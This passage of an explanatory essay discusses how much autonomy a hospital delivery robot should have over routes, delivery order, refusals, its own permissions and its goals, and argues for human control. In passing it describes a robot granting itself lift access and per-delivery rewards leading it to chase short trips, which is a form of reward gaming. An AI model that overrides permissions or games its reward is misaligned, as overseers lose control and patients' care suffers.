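| Refusing an instruction | Usually, if someone finds out at once | Depends on the delivery | Low to severe | Only on listed grounds |
| Its own permissions | The setting, but perhaps not the results | Usually | Severe | May ask for more but never grant it |
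| Final goals | Perhaps not | Yes | Severe | None |

Route choice is easy to leave to the robot. The robot detects a blocked corridor before any nurse does, it chooses routes all day, and a poor choice delays a delivery by a few minutes. The lumberjack effect is a minor worry here, because a nurse who has never followed the robot's route can still carry a tube to the laboratory. The nurse needs to know where the robot is, so the hospital should make it report its position.

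A mistake in the order of deliveries can be permanent, even though choosing the order looks like the same sort of decision. Suppose the robot is carrying a blood sample that will spoil in 20 minutes and a medicine that is due on a ward in 30. The laboratory is 8 minutes away in one direction and the ward 10 minutes away in the other. If the robot goes to the laboratory first, it delivers the sample after 8 minutes and the medicine after 26, so both are on time. If it goes to the ward first, the sample arrives after 28 minutes and is useless. The risk of a permanent mistake would normally be a reason to ask a nurse, but if the robot waits 15 minutes for an answer, the sample can't reach the laboratory until 23 minutes have passed, which is too late.

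The robot should therefore choose the order itself and report it. The hospital has to set the priorities, rather than the robot or the nurses, because every nurse has a reason to mark their own delivery urgent. The robot is then fairly autonomous from each nurse in choosing the order, but hardly autonomous from the hospital. Recovery is also harder than with routes. If the robot breaks down at night, staff need to know what it was carrying and how long each item will keep, so they need a current list that doesn't depend on the robot.

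Whether the robot may refuse an order, and whether a person may overrule the refusal, should depend on the order. The robot should stop when told to, even if it disagrees, though it may first move clear of a lift door or a fire exit. It should refuse to open a closed fire door, and a nurse shouldn't be able to overrule that. If a sample has no name on it, the robot might decline to take it but let the nurse insist, since the nurse may know that the sample comes from an anonymous trial. It should announce any refusal immediately, while somebody else still has time to act. A nurse who discovers an hour later that the robot never left has lost the chance to carry the sample instead.

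The hospital should be strictest about permissions. Suppose the only working lift is closed to robots and a patient needs a medicine quickly. The robot should call a person who can either open the lift or carry the medicine. Letting the robot give itself access might be faster, and an administrator could reverse the change with one click, but that wouldn't undo whatever the robot had done in the meantime. A robot that can grant itself one exception can also grant itself others. The US directive similarly lets a senior official waive the review of a weapon in cases of urgent military need. The hospital has to accept that the robot will occasionally be late because nobody answered. The hospital could safely let the robot restrict itself temporarily, for example by avoiding a lift that has just jolted, provided that the robot tells someone.

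The robot doesn't need a new final goal, however urgent a delivery is. It can set subgoals, such as recharging before the night shift, but its purpose should remain the hospital's. Leaving "change goal" off a menu isn't enough to ensure this. If the maker trains the robot with a reward for each completed delivery, the robot may learn to make ten short trips before one long, urgent one. It would then be pursuing a different goal without anyone having permitted the change. The hospital would notice only by checking how the robot uses its freedom over the order of deliveries, which is another reason to keep that list.

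Telling the manufacturer to provide "medium autonomy" would not settle any of these matters. Suppose the hospital scores two robots on each one, from 1 (no freedom) to 5 (complete freedom).

| Matter | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Route | 5 | 1 |
| Order of deliveries | 4 | 1 |
| Refusing an instruction | 3 | 2 |
| Its own permissions | 1 | 5 |
| Final goals | 1 | 5 |
| Average | 2.8 | 2.8 |

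Robot A is close to the arrangement described here. Robot B asks a nurse at every corner but can rewrite its own permissions and purpose, so no hospital should use it.

The manufacturer might instead interpret "medium" to mean that the robot asks for approval before every action. The nurses would then spend the day approving requests to use corridors. Anthropic's testers missed dangerous commands more often the longer they had been approving prompts, so a nurse who has approved corridor requests all morning might miss the danger in a request for access to the drug store.
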